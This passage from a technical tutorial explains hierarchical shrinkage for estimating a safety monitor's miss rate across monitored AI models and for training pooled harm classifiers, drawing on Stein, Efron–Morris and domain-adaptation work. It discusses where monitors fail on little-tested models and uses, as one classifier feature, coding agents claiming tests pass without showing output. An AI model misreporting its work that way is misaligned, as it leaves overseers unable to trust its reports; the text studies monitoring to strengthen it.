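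Let θ be the monitor's true miss rate on one model, meaning the rate the operator would observe with unlimited test data. The operator tests the monitor on n harmful responses from that model and observes a miss rate y, which varies around θ by chance with variance σ²/n. The term σ² is the variance of a single result (missed or flagged), which is about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when the miss rate is near 10 per cent.

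True miss rates also differ between monitored models. Suppose they vary around an average μ with variance τ². Then μ is the shared effect, θ − μ is the model-specific deviation, and τ² is the between-model variance. The usual assumption is that both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution:

y ~ N(θ, σ²/n) and θ ~ N(μ, τ²).

A compromise between the two sources of information has the form

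estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·μ,

where w is the weight on the model's own data. No pooling sets w to 1, and complete pooling sets it to 0. The error of the estimate is w(y − θ) + (1 − w)(μ − θ). The two parts are independent, so the expected squared error is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

The first term is the cost of trusting noisy data, and the second is the cost of ignoring real differences between models. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

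w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The University of Toronto notes on radon give the figures needed to check this formula. Lac Qui Parle county has two measurements, which average 2.60 on a logarithmic scale. In the hierarchical fit, the average across counties is 1.31, the variance between counties is 0.096 and the variance within a county is 0.637. The weight on Lac Qui Parle's own data is 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.637/2), or 0.23, and the estimate is 0.23 × 2.60 + 0.77 × 1.31, or 1.61, which matches the notes. Anoka county has 52 measurements, so its own data get a weight of 0.89.

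### The error of each policy

Substituting the three weights into the expected squared error gives σ²/n for no pooling, τ² for complete pooling, and

τ²(σ²/n) / (τ² + σ²/n)

for partial pooling. This last quantity is always smaller than the other two, but it is never less than half the smaller of them. Partial pooling can therefore at best halve the squared error of whichever simple policy suits the case.

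The table assumes that true miss rates average 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The last three columns give the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

| Harmful responses tested | Weight on own data | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 13.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 27% | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
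| 55 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 78% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

Complete pooling is nearly as good as partial pooling when a model has five tests, and no pooling is nearly as good when it has 1,000. An organisation that has five failures from one model and 1,000 from another would get a poor estimate for one of them if it applied either policy to both. It could switch policies at some number of tests, but it would need to know τ² to choose that number, and with τ² it could calculate the best weight directly.

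Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, suggest roughly estimating the average amount of shrinkage, 1 − w, before fitting anything complicated. If it is close to 0, separate estimates will do, and if it is close to 1, the common average will do. The case for partial pooling is strongest when it is near one half.

### Four misses in twenty

Miss rates cannot fall below zero, and misses come in whole numbers, so the beta distribution describes them better than the normal. A Beta(a, b) distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has mean a/(a + b). If the operator starts from this distribution and then observes m misses in n tests, the updated distribution is Beta(a + m, b + n − m), with mean

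(a + m) / (a + b + n).

The starting distribution, or prior, thus has the same effect as a + b earlier tests with a misses among them.

Suppose again that the miss rate averages 10 per cent across well-tested models, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A Beta(a, b) distribution with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). Setting 0.09/(a + b + 1) equal to 0.04² gives a + b of about 55, so the prior is close to Beta(5.5, 49.5) and has the weight of 55 observations.

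If the monitor misses 4 of 20 harmful responses from a rarely probed model, the observed miss rate is 20 per cent, but the pooled estimate is (5.5 + 4)/(55 + 20), or 12.7 per cent. The model's own data have a weight of 20/75, or 27 per cent, which would rise to half after 55 tests. If the monitor kept missing one response in five, the estimate would be 15 per cent at that point and about 18 per cent after 200 tests.

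If the monitor misses none of the 20, the estimate is 5.5/75, or about 7 per cent, which is higher than the model's observed rate of zero. But a clean record of that length is weak evidence, since a monitor with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would still catch all 20 responses about one time in eight. A developer might complain that the operator is blaming its model for failures on other companies' models, but after 200 tests without a miss, the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent. Pooling is more worrying for safety when it lowers an estimate. For a model with 8 misses in 20, the estimate would drop from 40 per cent to 18.

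These estimates depend heavily on the spread between models. If the spread were 1 point instead of 4, the prior would count as about 900 observations, and 4 misses in 20 would give an estimate of 10.2 per cent. If the spread were 15 points, the prior would count as 3 observations and the estimate would be 18.7 per cent.

### Estimating the between-model variance

Observed miss rates vary more than true ones because they include sampling error. When every model has the same number of tests, the variance of the observed rates is on average τ² + σ²/n, so the analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting σ²/n from the observed variance. Suppose ten models have 200 tests each and their observed miss rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Their variance is 0.0020, and the sampling variance is about 0.0004. The estimate of τ² is therefore about 0.0016, which means the true miss rates have an estimated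 standard deviation of 4 points. If the difference is negative, the analyst sets τ² to zero.

The number of monitored models limits how accurately the spread can be estimated, however many tests each model has. Suppose the true spread is 4 points and each model has 200 tests. With 50 models, the estimated spread will fall between 3.0 and 5.0 points in 95 per cent of cases. The range widens to 1.3 to 6.2 points with ten models and 0 to 8.4 with three. The model with 4 misses in 20 would have an estimated miss rate of 10 per cent if the spread were estimated at 0, and 16 per cent if it were estimated at 8.4 points.

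With three models, the estimate is also exactly zero about one time in five, which amounts to complete pooling. Morris and Lysy say that maximum likelihood, the most common method, often gives zero too. They warn that confidence intervals based on it can then have zero width, as if the analyst were certain that every unit had exactly the common value.

Even 23 groups can be too few to estimate the spread between groups accurately when each has little data. The free-throw data in the University of Toronto notes simulate 23 games with 4 to 20 attempts each. The lecturer set the spread between games at 0.5 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of scoring divided by the chance of missing), and the fitted model estimated it at 0.79.

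A Bayesian analyst puts a prior distribution on τ and averages over its plausible values instead of relying on one estimate. The choice of prior matters most when there are few groups. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends starting with a uniform prior on τ unless there are fewer than about five groups. His example uses experiments in eight schools on coaching for the SAT, an American school test scored from 200 to 800. With all eight schools, the uniform prior gave mostly plausible values for the spread between schools, below about 20 points. With only the first three, it gave substantial probability to spreads above 100 points, which Gelman considers unrealistic. Overestimating the spread leads to too little pooling.

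For the three schools, Gelman used a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points, which favours moderate values without ruling out large ones. He later came to prefer a half-normal prior, according to *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) on his blog. The post also describes priors that keep a single best estimate of the spread from being exactly zero. An operator with three or four well-tested models needs this kind of outside judgement, because so few models provide little evidence of how much a fifth might differ.

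### Stein's result

The argument so far has assumed that the true miss rates come from a common distribution, but shrinkage can reduce total error even without that assumption. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, Charles Stein (1956) considered several unknown means, with one normally distributed observation of each. The usual estimate of each mean is its own observation, which amounts to no pooling. Stein proved that if there are at least three means, some other method has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true means are.

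Stein and Willard James published a simple formula for such a method in 1961. Let X₁, …, X_k be the observations, V their common variance and μ₀ any guess made in advance. The James–Stein estimate of the i-th mean is

μ₀ + (1 − (k − 2)V/S)(X_i − μ₀), where S = Σ(X_i − μ₀)².

The guarantee requires at least three independent, normally distributed observations with the same known variance, and it applies to the total squared error, with every mean weighted equally. Shrinking toward the average of the data instead of a prior guess requires at least four means and replaces k − 2 with k − 3.

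With no pooling, the expected total squared error is kV. The James–Stein estimate always has a smaller expected error, which falls to 2V if every true mean equals the guess. A bad guess does little harm because it makes S large, so the formula barely moves the estimates.

If the means come from a common distribution, the term (k − 2)V/S in the formula is an unbiased estimate of V/(V + τ²), which is 1 − w, where w is the weight derived above. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives the average error under this assumption. It follows that the James–Stein estimate achieves a fraction (k − 2)/k of the improvement that would be possible if τ² were known, which is 80 per cent with ten monitored models but only a third with three.

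Stein's theorem holds even when the means are unrelated. Morris and Lysy point out that an analyst could use it to combine hospital success rates with butterfly populations. The improvement would usually be tiny, because unrelated quantities tend to lie far apart relative to their sampling error. The guarantee therefore holds for any set of monitored models, but the gain will be large only if their miss rates are similar or the data on each are very noisy.

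The guarantee covers only the total error over all units. Morris and Lysy apply the formula to success rates for heart bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals, measured on a scale where the sampling variance is 1. The formula moves each hospital's score 69 per cent of the way to the state average, so the best score falls from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total squared error drops from 10 to 4.5. But no method can guarantee a better estimate for every hospital whatever the true rates are, and some estimates may get worse. According to Efron and Morris, when k units are pooled, the expected squared error for one unit can be as much as k/4 times what it would be without pooling, or five times for 20 monitored models.

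Treating all errors as equally important is also questionable. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would accept a worse estimate for their own hospital in return for better ones elsewhere. An operator may care much more about an accurate estimate for a model with millions of users than for a research prototype. Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of a miss rate equally, although underestimates are usually more dangerous.

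### Baseball players and a statistical test

Efron and Morris tested the method on batting averages, the share of a player's times at bat that end in a hit. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted exactly 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their averages for the rest of it. According to Albert (2024), in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, Efron and Morris wanted one exceptional hitter, chose Roberto Clemente, and then looked for others with the same number of at-bats because the formula requires equal variances.

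The James–Stein formula moved each player's early average 79 per cent of the way to the group average. Frank Robinson had hit .378 in his first 45 at-bats. The formula predicted .286 for the rest of the season, and he hit .298. On a scale that makes the sampling variances roughly equal, Efron and Morris got a total squared error of 17.56 with each player's own early average and 5.01 with the shrunken estimates. In ordinary batting averages, Albert gives the totals as 0.077 and 0.022. Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players, though not for Clemente.

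Complete pooling would have done almost as well as partial pooling in this study, although the study is often used to illustrate partial pooling. Predicting the group average for every player gives a total squared error of about 5.7, compared with 5.01 for partial pooling and 17.56 for using each player's own early average. Over 45 at-bats, differences in true ability affected the players' averages much less than luck did, so most of the improvement came from giving those early averages little weight.

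Another experiment by Efron and Morris, on error rates, separates the policies more clearly. Pearson's chi-square test should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, but in small samples the actual rate differs. Efron and Morris simulated the test 500 times at each of 17 sample sizes and estimated the false-alarm rate for each size. They then calculated the exact rates to check the estimates. The total squared error, in units of the sampling variance, was 18.9 for the separate estimates, 23.4 for assuming 5 per cent throughout, and 10.2 for the James–Stein estimates.

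Complete pooling was nearly the best policy for the baseball players and the worst for the chi-square test. Partial pooling did best both times because it adjusted the amount of shrinkage to the data. However, Efron and Morris say they chose these examples because they expected the method to work well, though they also say they left out no negative results.

### Unequal amounts of data

The original James–Stein formula requires equal variances, so it does not fit monitored models with unequal numbers of known failures. Morris and Lysy examine this problem with data from 31 New York hospitals, which had between 67 and 1,340 bypass patients each. One hospital had 3 deaths among 67 patients (4.5 per cent) and another had 35 among 729 (4.8 per cent), both well above the overall rate of 2.8 per cent. The larger hospital's record is much stronger evidence of a real problem, so its estimate should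 move less toward the overall rate.

Statisticians have extended Stein's guarantee to unequal variances, but the resulting method moves the small hospital's rate less than the large one's, the reverse of what partial pooling should do. On Morris and Lysy's scale, it moves the small hospital 8 per cent of the way to the average and the large one 87 per cent. Morris and Lysy explain that when the variances are very unequal, a guarantee on the unweighted total error for every possible set of true rates more or less forces this pattern. When they instead assume that the true rates come from a common distribution, they move the small hospital 93 per cent of the way and the large one 57.5 per cent.

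That assumption also makes it possible to improve the estimates for individual units, at least on average. In simulations using the 31 hospitals' sampling variances, Morris and Lysy found that their method reduced the expected error for every hospital, most of all for those with the fewest patients. The expected error is an average over true rates drawn from the assumed distribution, so a hospital whose true rate is far from the rest can still get a worse estimate.

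Shrinkage can change which unit looks worst. Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29 per cent above its expected level, with a standard error of 30 points. The next was 21 per cent above, with a standard error of 4 points. After shrinkage, the first city was only 3.5 per cent above its expected level and the second was 19 per cent above. Similarly, an operator who ranks monitored models by observed miss rate can end up spending the most effort on a model that looks worst only because it has had little testing.

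### Exchangeability and covariates

Moving every estimate toward the same average makes sense only if the monitored models are exchangeable. Before seeing the test results, the operator must have no reason to expect a higher miss rate on one model than on another, and must be able to swap the models' names without changing any prediction. Exchangeable models can still have very different miss rates.

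Exchangeability often fails because operators already know about relevant differences between models. If one model writes long chains of reasoning and the monitor was trained on short answers, the operator has reason, even before testing, to expect more misses on that model. Differences in labelling can also break exchangeability. The University of Toronto notes describe a project to rank restaurant chains by food-safety violations, where Calgary inspectors recorded far fewer violations than Toronto inspectors, largely because the two cities counted different things. Similarly, if one team labels borderline responses as harmful and another does not, the monitor may appear to miss more on the first team's models even if it works equally well on both.

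The remedy is to include what the operator knows as covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as a model's family, size or training method. The operator replaces the common average μ with a prediction from a regression:

θ_j = β₀ + β₁x_j1 + β₂x_j2 + … + u_j,

where θ_j is the miss rate on model j, the x's are its covariates and u_j is its remaining deviation. The formula then shrinks each estimate toward the prediction for models of that kind. Only the deviations u_j now have to be exchangeable, and τ² becomes their variance. With miss rates, analysts usually put the log-odds of θ_j on the left so that predictions stay between 0 and 1. Albert uses this form, without covariates, to refit the baseball data. A tutorial from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, applies hierarchical methods to the same data and to deaths after surgery, and similar tools exist for AI evaluation.

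Suppose the monitor misses 16 per cent of harmful responses from reasoning models on average, with a spread of 3 points among them, and the new model with 4 misses in 20 is a reasoning model. Its prior then has a mean of 16 per cent and counts as about 148 observations, so the estimate is 16.5 per cent instead of 12.7. With no misses in 20, the estimate would be 14 per cent instead of 7.

Covariates can also describe change over time. Albert recounts how Morris studied whether Ty Cobb's true ability ever exceeded a .400 average. Cobb's seasons were not exchangeable, because players improve and then decline. Morris therefore fitted a curve through the seasons and shrank each season's average toward the curve instead of toward Cobb's career average. In Albert's modern version of the analysis, the probability that Cobb was a true .400 hitter in at least one season is 0.76. If a monitor's miss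 rate has been rising or falling across versions of the monitored model, an operator could likewise fit a curve through the versions and shrink each version's estimated miss rate toward it.

Efron and Morris tried a simpler adjustment with the chi-square test. In theory, the test's false-alarm rate gets closer to 5 per cent as samples grow, so they divided the 17 sample sizes into a group of smaller sizes and a group of larger ones and estimated the amount of shrinkage separately for each. The total error fell only from 10.2 to 9.9, although the spread of the true rates did differ between the two groups as expected.

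Each covariate also leaves less information for estimating τ². When the James–Stein formula shrinks toward a regression with r coefficients, counting β₀, k − 2 becomes k − r − 2. If an operator monitors five models and includes both size and training method as covariates, r is 3, so k − r − 2 is zero and the formula does no shrinking.

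## Training a classifier with shared and model-specific parts

An engineer can shrink a classifier's weights toward shared values, just as they would shrink a miss rate. But a classifier may have thousands of weights, and training has to estimate the shared values and each model's deviations from them together.

For monitored model m, the hierarchical logistic model is

log-odds of harm = (a₀ + aₘ) + (w₀ + vₘ)·x,

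where x is the list of numbers that describes a prompt or response. The shared intercept a₀ and the shared weights w₀ are the same for all monitored models, while the deviations aₘ and vₘ belong to model m alone. The dot stands for the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes.

Suppose one of the classifier's inputs is 1 when a coding agent reports that all tests pass without showing any test output, and 0 otherwise. With a shared weight of 2.0, such a report multiplies the odds of harm by e², or about 7.4. An agent that nearly always runs its tests might have a deviation of −1.5, which lowers its total weight to 0.5 and the multiplier to about 1.6. For a new agent without labels, the deviations are zero, so the classifier uses only the shared weights.

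Each number in x must have the same meaning for every monitored model, so activations must first be converted, for example into Bakker and Louizos's distances from reference texts.

### The training objective

Training minimises

Σₘ Lₘ + λ₀‖w₀‖² + λᵥ Σₘ ‖vₘ‖² + λₐ Σₘ aₘ².

Lₘ is the total log loss on model m's labelled examples. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The remaining terms are penalties, and ‖w₀‖² is the sum of the squared shared weights.

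If λᵥ and λₐ are very large, any deviation adds more to the penalty than it removes from the log loss, so all the deviations are practically zero. This is complete pooling. If the two penalties are close to zero, each model's total weights can fit its own data freely, which is no pooling. But nothing then limits the size of the weights, and a rarely probed model has too few labels to determine them. A more sensible version of no pooling keeps λᵥ moderate and makes λ₀ very large, so that the shared weights are practically zero and each model has its own classifier with an ordinary penalty.

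Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil divided weights into shared and task-specific parts in their 2004 paper on regularised multi-task learning. They used support vector machines, which replace the log loss with one that ignores examples the classifier already gets right by a clear margin. With these penalties, the shared weights end up near the average of the models' total weights. If there are M models and uₘ = w₀ + vₘ is the total for model m, setting the derivative with respect to w₀ to zero gives

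w₀ = λᵥ Σₘ uₘ / (λ₀ + Mλᵥ).

With ten models and equal penalties, w₀ is 10/11 of the average.

### One weight by hand

A squared penalty has the same effect as a normal prior distribution. If τ is the spread of the models' true weights around the shared value, the matching penalty is λᵥ = 1/(2τ²). A spread of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and a spread of 0.1 gives a penalty of 50. These figures assume the software sums the loss over examples. If it averages the loss over n examples, the engineer has to divide the penalties by n.

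Take the weight on unsupported test reports again. The shared value is 2.0 and the spread between models is 0.5. The new agent's own labels give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 1. By the formula for miss rates, the agent's own estimate gets a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²), or 0.2, and the result is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.7.

The deviation estimated from the agent's own data alone is −1.5, but the fitted deviation is only −0.3. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error and give a total weight of 1.25, and a hundred times as many would give 0.56. Until more labels are available, the monitor will raise too many false alarms about the agent if it really is more honest than the others. With an unusually dishonest agent, the monitor would instead miss too much dishonesty. A prior with heavier tails than the normal would let such an agent's weight move further from the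 shared weight.

The calculation is approximate because it considers one weight at a time, whereas training fits them all together. But it shows that the amount of shrinkage can differ from weight to weight within one classifier. *Hierarchical Bayesian Domain Adaptation* (Finkel and Manning, 2009) gives the example of a classifier that recognises people's names in British and American news. If "Nigel" appears only in the British articles, those articles raise the shared weight for that word, and the American classifier ends up with a similar weight because the American articles contain no evidence about the word. Similarly, a phrase that appears in attacks on one monitored model can raise the scores of similar attacks on the others. If two models have plenty of data and the phrase means different things in each, their weights can still differ.

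### Duplicated features

Daumé (2007), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, found a way to train shared and specific weights with ordinary software. The engineer gives the classifier several copies of the features. With three monitored models, A, B and C, the inputs are

- (x, x, 0, 0) for a response from A,
- (x, 0, x, 0) for a response from B,
- (x, 0, 0, x) for a response from C.

Every response uses the weights on the first copy, so these are the shared weights w₀. The weights on the other copies are each model's deviations from w₀. K models require K + 1 copies, so 100 monitored models and 4,096 features would need 413,696 weights, which is small by current standards.

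Daumé tested the method on language tasks such as labelling parts of speech, using text from different sources. Each source corresponds to a monitored model in a safety team's data. The learned weights often made sense. For example, an initial capital letter was generally good evidence of a name, but the weights specific to Usenet, an early internet discussion system, reduced its influence because many email addresses and web links there also began with capitals.

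The table shows the percentage of words labelled wrongly in four of the 20 tests. The last two rows give results for sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American writing.

| Target text | Trained on other sources only | Own data only | All data together | Duplicated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
| Wall Street Journal | 6.63 | 4.35 | 4.33 | 4.11 |
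| Brown, science fiction | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.89 |
| Brown, humour | 5.78 | 9.13 | 5.71 | 6.30 |

Duplicating features came first or tied for first in 12 of the 20 tests. The other eight tests used the separate sections of the Brown corpus. On these, the method always did worse than training on all the data together, but better than training only on the section's own data. Daumé suggests that these sections were so similar to the other sources that extra weights did not help.

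### Separate penalties for shared weights and deviations

Finkel and Manning proved that duplicating features, as Daumé's method does, is equivalent to the hierarchical model with equal penalties on the shared weights and the deviations (λ₀ = λᵥ). Equal penalties imply that the differences between sources are as large as the shared weights, which allows too much freedom when the sources are similar. Finkel and Manning used separate data to choose a spread of 1 for the shared weights and 0.1 for the deviations, which made the penalty on deviations 100 times larger. Multiplying the model-specific copies of the features by 0.1 in Daumé's method gives the same result.

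The table compares how well the methods find names and similar expressions in three collections of news articles, and how well they parse the grammar of text from six news sources. The first three rows give F1, and the last gives the average percentage of words attached to the correct part of the sentence.

| Task | No pooling | Complete pooling | Equal penalties | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
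| Names, MUC-6 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| Names, MUC-7 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Names, CoNLL | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Parsing, six sources | 83.2 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

Separate penalties did best or tied for best in every row, but complete pooling was just as good for parsing, where it beat the hierarchical parser on three sources and lost on the other three. Complete pooling was also at a disadvantage on MUC-7 because the collections used different lists of labels. When Finkel and Manning gave the pooled classifier a list of the labels possible in each collection, its F1 rose from 76.1 to 78.8. A team that pools monitoring data should therefore check for differences in labelling rules before attributing a poor result to differences between the monitored models.

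Finkel and Manning also describe a version with an intermediate level, such as one set of weights for speech and another for written text. For monitored models, the intermediate level could be the model family. A new Qwen model would then start from the weights for Qwen models, which shrink toward the weights for all models.

### Spam filters for 433,167 people

*Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2009) describes the largest early test, which was on spam filtering for Yahoo email. Most users label few emails or none, but all of them expect a working spam filter, and they disagree about what counts as spam. The researchers therefore gave each user personal weights in addition to a set of global weights. They used 3.2 million labelled emails from 433,167 users, or about seven each, training on the first ten days of email and testing on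 the next four.

With 40 million different words, the personal weights alone could have numbered 16 trillion. To save memory, Weinberger and colleagues used a hash function, which assigns each combination of user and word seemingly at random to one of a limited number of slots. Combinations in the same slot share a weight. About four million slots were enough because unrelated combinations interfered little with each other.

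Weinberger and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of legitimate email went to spam, then compared the filter with one that had only global weights. The personalised filter let through up to 30 per cent less spam on average. For users with the most training emails, the reduction reached 65 per cent. Users with no training emails still got almost 20 per cent less spam. They think these users benefited because the other users' personal weights absorbed individual tastes, which left the global weights closer to the common definition of spam.

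When the monitored model has no labels, this is a reason to give the well-tested models their own deviations. If one of them fails in an unusual way, or its labellers follow an unusual rule, its deviations can absorb some of that quirk, so less of it affects the shared weights. The benefit may be smaller than it was for spam, since a company can impose one definition of harm on its labellers. A data agreement prevented the spam researchers from publishing absolute error rates, so the 20 per cent could be a large or small amount of spam. They did not test purely personal filters, because users without training emails would have got random guesses.

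### Balancing, fitting and choosing penalties

Before training, the engineer must decide how much each monitored model should count. Daumé warns that a large dataset can "wash out" a small one and suggests giving the large dataset's examples less weight. If it is ten times larger, each of its examples might count for 0.1, though Daumé chooses the exact figure by testing on held-out data. Reducing the large dataset's weight is safer than increasing the small one's, because if five examples each count 1,000 times, training treats them as 5,000 independent observations and hardly shrinks the deviations.

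The hierarchical model also partly balances the influence of different models. In the normal approximation, model m's influence on a shared weight is proportional to 1/(τ² + sₘ²), where sₘ is the standard error of that model's own estimate. Suppose one model has a standard error of 0.01 and another has 1. Under complete pooling, τ is zero and the first model has 10,000 times as much influence as the second. If τ is 0.5, it has only five times as much.

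Fitting the classifier is routine because the objective is convex, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Finkel and Manning found that training took little longer than training a single pooled classifier. An engineer can also alternate between fitting the shared weights and fitting the deviations until neither changes.

The engineer needs two kinds of test to choose the penalties. The first holds out some examples from every monitored model. It measures how well the classifier handles new responses from models in the training data, but it gives little information about models absent from training. For the second, the engineer holds out all the data from one model, trains on the rest, and tests on the held-out model, then repeats this for each model in turn. The engineer should also run this second test with 10 or 50 of the held-out model's labels added back to the training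 data. Without any labels, the held-out model's deviations are zero, so the test measures only the shared weights. Adding a few labels shows whether λᵥ lets the classifier adapt at the right speed.

If several models answered the same prompt, all their answers must be on the same side of the split, or the classifier can score well by recognising the prompt. With only four or five monitored models, holding out whole models gives a very rough estimate of the best penalty, for the same reason that so few models give a rough estimate of τ².

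### Updating the deviations

When new labels arrive for one monitored model, the engineer can keep w₀ fixed and refit only that model's deviations. This resembles an older method by Chelba and Acero, described by Daumé, that trains a classifier on the large dataset and then penalises a new classifier for differing from the first. Daumé expected joint training to work better because it can also adjust the shared weights. But the two-step method clearly came second in Daumé's tests outside the separate Brown sections, so it is a reasonable choice between full training runs.

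LinkedIn does something similar on a large scale. Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems*, describe a recommender with shared weights and separate weights for each member and each job. They refit the shared weights about once a month and the individual ones about once a day. Simply continuing to train on the newest data makes the classifier overfit those data and forget the earlier ones. Ouyang and colleagues instead add the penalty

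(λ_f/2)(w − w_old)ᵀH(w − w_old)

to the loss on the new data. The matrix H records how precisely the earlier data determined each weight. If the old standard error of a single weight is s, its entry in H is 1/s², so weights with strong evidence behind them move little and poorly determined ones move freely. A full H for 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million entries, but Ouyang and colleagues also offer an approximation that keeps only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal.

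The factor λ_f controls how much the old data count, and values near 1 worked best at LinkedIn. A lower value would make sense after the monitored model is upgraded, since the old labels describe a different version's behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues still retrain from scratch periodically, because performance would otherwise deteriorate.

### Which parts to free first

With very few labels, an engineer may want to estimate only part of the deviation, starting with the intercept aₘ because it is a single number. The intercept corrects scores that are too high or too low across a whole model, for example because that model produces harmful responses more often than the others. With more labels, the engineer can let a few weights vary, and eventually all of them.

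Medical statisticians have studied this order in detail, because hospitals often adapt risk formulas built elsewhere. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a target hospital with limited data and a larger set of patients from elsewhere. They compared training on the target data alone with two ways of adjusting a formula trained on all the data. One changed only the intercept, and the other also multiplied every weight by a common factor.

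The table shows the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. These results are for the case where the two populations differed in their mix of patients, their overall risk and the effect of one risk factor. The range covers 95 per cent of the simulation runs.

| Method | Median slope | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
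| New intercept | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| New intercept and common factor | 0.95 | 0.72–1.24 |

Changing only the intercept gave stable results, but they were consistently too extreme because this change could not correct the risk factor's effect. Adding the common factor corrected this on average but made individual results much less predictable. Borrowed data helped most when target data were scarce. When the two populations were identical, borrowed data raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 in the smallest samples and by less than 0.01 in samples four times as large.

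A new intercept can be enough when the main difference is overall risk. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a formula for predicting death from any cause in lung patients had average errors of up to 0.46 in log-odds on newer data. Refitting the intercept generally brought the average error close to zero. One of the target groups had only 235 patients.

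These results concern the accuracy of predicted risks, but a monitor is mainly used to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. Changing the intercept or multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the order of one model's scores, so neither adjustment improves recall at a given false-alarm rate if the operator already sets a separate threshold for each monitored model. If a model's harmful responses score below its harmless ones, only new weights or new features can help.

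Statisticians sometimes use a formal test to decide how much of a model to refit. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction models*, a study of deaths after heart-valve replacement, uses a procedure with four options: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and common factor, or new weights throughout. It selects new weights only if there is enough evidence that they differ from the old ones. With only a handful of labelled failures, such a test will rarely detect even a large difference. It can also select changes of little practical value. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the test favoured refitting all the weights, although performance differed little between the methods.

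The hierarchical model avoids this all-or-nothing choice. A small λₐ lets the intercept adapt after a few labels, and a large λᵥ keeps the weights near their shared values until there is more evidence. The engineer can also use smaller penalties for the weights that vary most among the well-tested models, or combine the features into, say, five shared scores for different kinds of harm and let each monitored model have its own weight on each score, which leaves five deviations to estimate instead of 4,096.

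### Fine-tuning and adapters

Neural networks can divide their parameters in the same way. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) rewrites Daumé's method as a set of shared parameters plus a set for each data source, trained together, and bases a neural version on this. Engineers often use simpler methods with a similar effect.

One method is to train a network on all the monitored models' data and then fine-tune a copy on each model's own data. If the fine-tuning is short, the weights stay close to their shared starting point. In the one-weight example, the shared value was 2.0 and the agent's own estimate was 0.5 with a standard error of 1, so the loss on the agent's data is roughly (w − 0.5)²/2. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from 2.0 to 1.85 and then to 1.715, so two steps give almost the same answer as the prior with a spread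 of 0.5. After 50 steps the weight is 0.51, and the shared value has almost no influence. The number of steps therefore controls how close the weights stay to the shared values, as λᵥ does, and the engineer should choose it with the same held-out tests.

The other method keeps the shared network fixed and trains a small adapter for each monitored model. In a common design, the adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to one of the network's large weight matrices, whereas ACT-ViT's adapters only convert the shared network's inputs. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter of the common design has 65,536 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter's small size limits how each model's classifier can differ from the shared network, but 20 labelled failures are still far too few to estimate 65,536 parameters without further constraint,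 so the engineer also needs a penalty or a short training run.

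## Do different models fail in the same way?

The three positions first disagree about how much the monitored models differ, which determines how strongly an engineer should pull each model's weights toward the shared ones. Researchers can study the difference by training a probe on one model (the source), applying it unchanged to another (the target), and comparing it with a probe trained on the target's own labels. If harm is related to activations in the same way in both models, the source probe should do about as well as the target's own. The test is meaningful only if the two models' activations are in common coordinates.

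### Distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos call their reference texts anchors. For a text with activations u and an anchor with activations v, they calculate the angle between the two,

s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) ).

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles.

Using the angles between texts and anchors solves the problem of shuffled activations. In the earlier example, a text had activations 3 and 1 in one model and 1 and 3 in its shuffled copy, so a probe with weights 2 and −1 gave scores of 5 and −1. Suppose an anchor has activations 1 and 0 in the original and 0 and 1 in the copy. The angle between text and anchor is 18.4 degrees in both, so a probe that takes this angle as input gives both models the same score. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change the angles either, but stretching some dimensions more than others does, and so does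 adding a constant to every text's activations.

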